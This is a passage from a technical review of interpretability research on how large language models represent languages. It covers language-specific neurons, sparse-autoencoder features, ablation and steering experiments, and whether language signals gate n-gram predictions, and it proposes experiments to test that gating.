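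The researchers chose the 1% cut-off, so the total does not measure how many neurons the model needs for a language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tries cut-offs from 1% to 5%. LAPE can also miss neurons that are more active on one language but still respond to others. A neuron that is active on 90% of French tokens and 30% of tokens in each of the other six languages has an entropy of 1.83, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages, so it would probably not be selected.

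Tang and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting all those for one language to zero and measuring perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text too recent to be in the training data. Perplexity rose mostly in the matching language. The same pattern appeared in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2, four other open models.

They also asked the 70-billion-parameter model questions in each language, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. These are some of the average grades:

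| Neurons set to zero | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 | 2.99 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 | 2.56 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Japanese | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 1.84 |

Removing random neurons made little difference, so the damage is not just a result of removing thousands of neurons. But removing the French neurons hurt Spanish almost as much as removing the Spanish neurons did, and vice versa. For question answering, the two sets look like samples from one set of Romance-language neurons. Removing the Chinese or Japanese neurons also affected the other language, and about 25% of the two languages' neurons overlap.

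One published answer suggests that the Chinese neurons are partly specific to a script. When asked a question in Simplified Chinese with these neurons turned off, the model answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. This is only one example, but it fits Verma and colleagues' finding that many language-specific units respond to the writing system.

Tang and colleagues also raised the neurons for a language to their average activation in that language. The 70-billion-parameter model often replies in the wrong language, but with this change the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. The neurons therefore affect which language the model writes in, and not just how well it writes.

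About 7,000 of the neurons were in the second layer. Layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for translations of the same text, which became more similar in the early layers and less similar again near the end. They infer that the bottom layers convert each language into a shared representation and the top layers convert it back into words.

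These experiments show that the neurons detect language and have a large effect on the output, but not whether they affect it directly or through later units. Neurons in the last few layers have few or no layers after them, so they must work mostly by raising or lowering the logits of particular tokens. Neurons in the second layer could gate other units or only recognise the words of each language, and zero-ablating the whole set at once would not distinguish the two.

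### A few dictionary features for each language

Sparse autoencoders give a much shorter list of language-specific units. Deng and colleagues scored dictionary features much as Gurnee and colleagues scored neurons, by average activation in one language minus the average over the other nine. The texts were translations of the same sentences, so they differed mainly in language, not topic. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest.

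They then removed the top two features for a language from the residual stream at one layer. If $\hat d$ is a feature's direction with length 1, the ablation is

$$x' = x - \hat d\,(\hat d \cdot x)$$

This removes everything in the stream along that direction, including contributions from other features. The loss rose mainly on text in the matching language.

In some layers, ablating the top two French features together raised the loss on French text much more than the two separate ablations combined, which Deng and colleagues call synergy. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects roughly added up. If either feature is enough for later layers to process the text as French, the loss would rise only when both are ablated. But part of the synergy could come from measuring loss, since increases in loss need not add up even when the changes in logits do. Repeating the comparison on logits would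 show how much synergy remains.

In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found a language's features using text in that language alone. They listed the features that were active in every one of 100 sentences, then removed any that were also active in every one of 100 sequences of random tokens of similar length, since these probably respond to punctuation or some other general pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, this removed nearly all the listed features, typically leaving fewer than five per language.

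For each language other than English, the strongest remaining feature was active on that language and close to zero on the four others tested. Ablating the top two features in a layer raised the loss substantially in the matching language but hardly at all in the others. The effect was generally larger in later layers. Features that directly boost a language's tokens would explain this, because features near the end of the model can change the logits without much interference. Repair would also explain it, because an early ablation leaves more layers that can work out the language again.

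English had fewer features than the other languages, and ablating them changed almost nothing in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts in models trained mostly on English. Their filter may also be responsible. If a third of the vocabulary were English words or pieces (an illustrative figure), 30 random tokens would contain none only about once in 190,000 sequences. A feature that responded to English tokens would then be active in almost every random sequence, so the filter would remove it. A German feature would survive, because many random sequences would contain no German. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also found few English neurons with a method that uses no random text.

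A count of fewer than five features is compatible with a count of several thousand neurons. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream, and many neurons in the preceding layers can write to the same direction. Each layer also has its own dictionary, so the feature counts add up across layers.

Both groups used their features to control the model's language. Wong and colleagues gave three models an English sentence to translate without naming the target language, and added a vector built from the features to one layer. This beat the best alternative that also needs only one language by up to 4.7 times, on a score that combines using the right language with translation quality. Deng and colleagues added a separate steering vector only at tokens where their language features were active. They call the features "gating signals", but they wrote the gating rule themselves, so the result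 shows that the features are good detectors, not that the model itself uses them to gate anything.

### Swapping the language in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how language features in Claude 3.5 Haiku work alongside features for concepts that many languages share. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages. According to Anthropic, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated each time and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

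A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* adds that language-specific features were often near the input or output, with the shared ones in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues found roughly the same arrangement for neurons. The review also says that the researchers could change one part of the calculation at a time. When they replaced "opposite" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another, the model's answer changed accordingly.

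This shows that the model represents the language and the concept separately, and that the language features affect which word comes out. It may look like gating, since the same concept leads to "grand" in French and "large" in English. But addition can do the same. Suppose the concept of largeness adds 10 to the logit of the right word in every language, and the French features add 5 to every French word:

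| Next word | From the concept | From the French features | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grand" | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| "large" | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| "大" | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Each of 1,000 other French words | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If we ignore all other words, "grand" has a probability of about 94%. If the Chinese features replace the French ones, the extra 5 goes to Chinese words and "大" is ahead by the same margin. No unit in this example depends on whether another is active, so the interaction term from the earlier section on contextual n-grams is zero. To find out whether Claude does more than this, one would have to measure that term in Claude.

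### Language neurons in a circuit

Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym task on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but traced the calculation through individual neurons instead of learned features. They used 54 prompts, covering six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in nine languages. For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the five most likely next tokens and kept the neurons above a small threshold. They then used AUROC to measure how well each neuron's contribution separated one language from the rest. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the neuron always contributes more in that language than in the others.

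Arora and colleagues found hundreds of neurons that separated the languages well, but only tens that tracked the word or the property it described, such as temperature. The language neurons were spread through the whole model, with a large peak in the final layers. One neuron in the last layer contributed an average of 24% on the Hindi prompts and 0% on the others. They found no neuron that controls the output language by itself.

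Each language has only six prompts, so it is less certain than the scores suggest that the neurons are specific to one language. A neuron that contributed to five of the six Arabic prompts and to none of the other 48 would score 0.917. One neuron that contributed only to the German prompts has an automatic description that begins with Dutch articles and conjunctions. There were no Dutch prompts, so the test could not show which language the neuron responds to.

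This task provides evidence of detection and an estimate of each neuron's contribution to the answer. It does not show whether the neurons gate one another, and the estimation method makes this especially hard to see. Arora and colleagues compute contributions by replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match them on the given prompt, which hides any interaction between two inputs. A neuron for German and a neuron for " die in" would therefore both appear to contribute to the prediction " der", whether the second depended on the first or the model added their effects. The researchers check their circuits for grammar tasks by ablating neurons in the real model, but they do not report such a test for the language neurons.

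Llama's design also allows a kind of gating that Pythia's does not. A Pythia neuron applies a nonlinearity to one weighted sum of its input. In Llama, each neuron multiplies two:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot x)\,(w_2 \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to GELU. Suppose $w_1 \cdot x$ is 2 in German text and −4 in English, and $w_2 \cdot x$ is 1 after " die in" and 0 after other pairs. The neuron's activation after " die in" is 1.76 in German and −0.07 in English, and it is 0 after other pairs in either language. One neuron therefore combines the language and the n-gram without a carefully set threshold. A search for contextual n-grams in Llama should target neurons in which one of the two weight vectors points towards the language signal and the other towards the n-gram.

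This also matters for LAPE, because Tang and colleagues count a LLaMA neuron as active whenever the first factor is positive, even though the second factor can be zero or negative. A neuron could therefore count as active on nearly every French token while contributing nothing on most of them.

### Programming languages

The evidence about programming languages in larger models is more limited. Gurnee and colleagues' probes suggest that single neurons become better at identifying a programming language as models grow, but this is evidence only of detection. The same limitation applies to Templeton and colleagues' Python features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which also fire to some extent on Java. A feature that fired equally on both languages would be a poor gate for some completions, since ":" follows "else" in Python and "{" usually follows it in Java.

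Gating would be convenient to test in code, because programming languages use the same words with different continuations. After "for i", Python usually continues with "in" and Go with ":=" or a comma. The names in a program also indicate its language much less clearly than the words of a German sentence do, so it should be easier to write prompts that differ only in the language feature.

### Is a single neuron still the right unit?

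A single neuron is probably too small a unit for studying how a large model represents French. Ablating the best French neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia barely changes the loss, and Arora and colleagues found hundreds of neurons involved in choosing a language for a one-word answer. But some individual neurons can still matter a great deal in a model of 8 billion parameters. When Arora and colleagues tested whether the model could name a state's capital, changing one neuron made it answer with the state instead in most of the 50 examples.

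A direction or a small set of directions may be a better unit for language. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) make the general case for this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They train a rotation, or a more flexible linear transformation, to move two functions into separate sets of coordinates, then ablate one set at a time and check whether the damage is confined to one function. In small recurrent tanh networks that had learned several unrelated tasks, separating two of the tasks by neuron scored 0.00 on their measure of selective damage. Rotating first scored 0.37, and the more flexible transformation scored 0.47. In networks with a softplus nonlinearity, which is close to ReLU, separating by neuron already scored 0.59.

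They also report that syntax and meaning occupy separable subspaces in language models. They did not try to separate languages, but the method would suit that task because it trains on pairs of sentences that match in one respect and differ in the other, as translations do.

Dictionary features are also directions, but they miss part of each activation, and the dictionary's size affects which features appear. Arora and colleagues prefer neurons partly for this reason. Ablating a feature or a subspace still makes sense for removing the language signal, because a single neuron carries too little of it. But the nonlinearity that combines the language with an n-gram acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to look at neurons when searching for the units that respond to the signal.

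### A contextual n-gram test for a large model

None of these studies tests whether a language feature gates an n-gram. They ablate or add a language signal and measure the loss, the grade or the language of the output. All three would also change if the signal only boosted a language's tokens. Arora and colleagues measure contributions, which cannot distinguish addition from gating.

Existing tools would be enough to run this experiment. Llama 3.1 8B has public dictionaries for every layer, and Wong and colleagues have already identified German features in it. One could take a random sample of German trigrams that the model completes well and run the four-case comparison proposed earlier for L3N669, pinning the German features instead of a neuron.

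Pinning the features at one layer might not be enough, because the words are still German and later layers could detect the language again. In that case, the features would have to be pinned in every later layer too. It would also be worth running the reverse test, switching on the German features in English text.

The Pythia models are better suited to studying how gating changes with size, because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. If gating exists to reduce interference, as Quirke and colleagues conjecture, it should weaken as the models get larger. Experiments on the larger models would have to treat the language signal as a subspace or a group of neurons, because otherwise a smaller effect could just mean that less of the signal had been removed.
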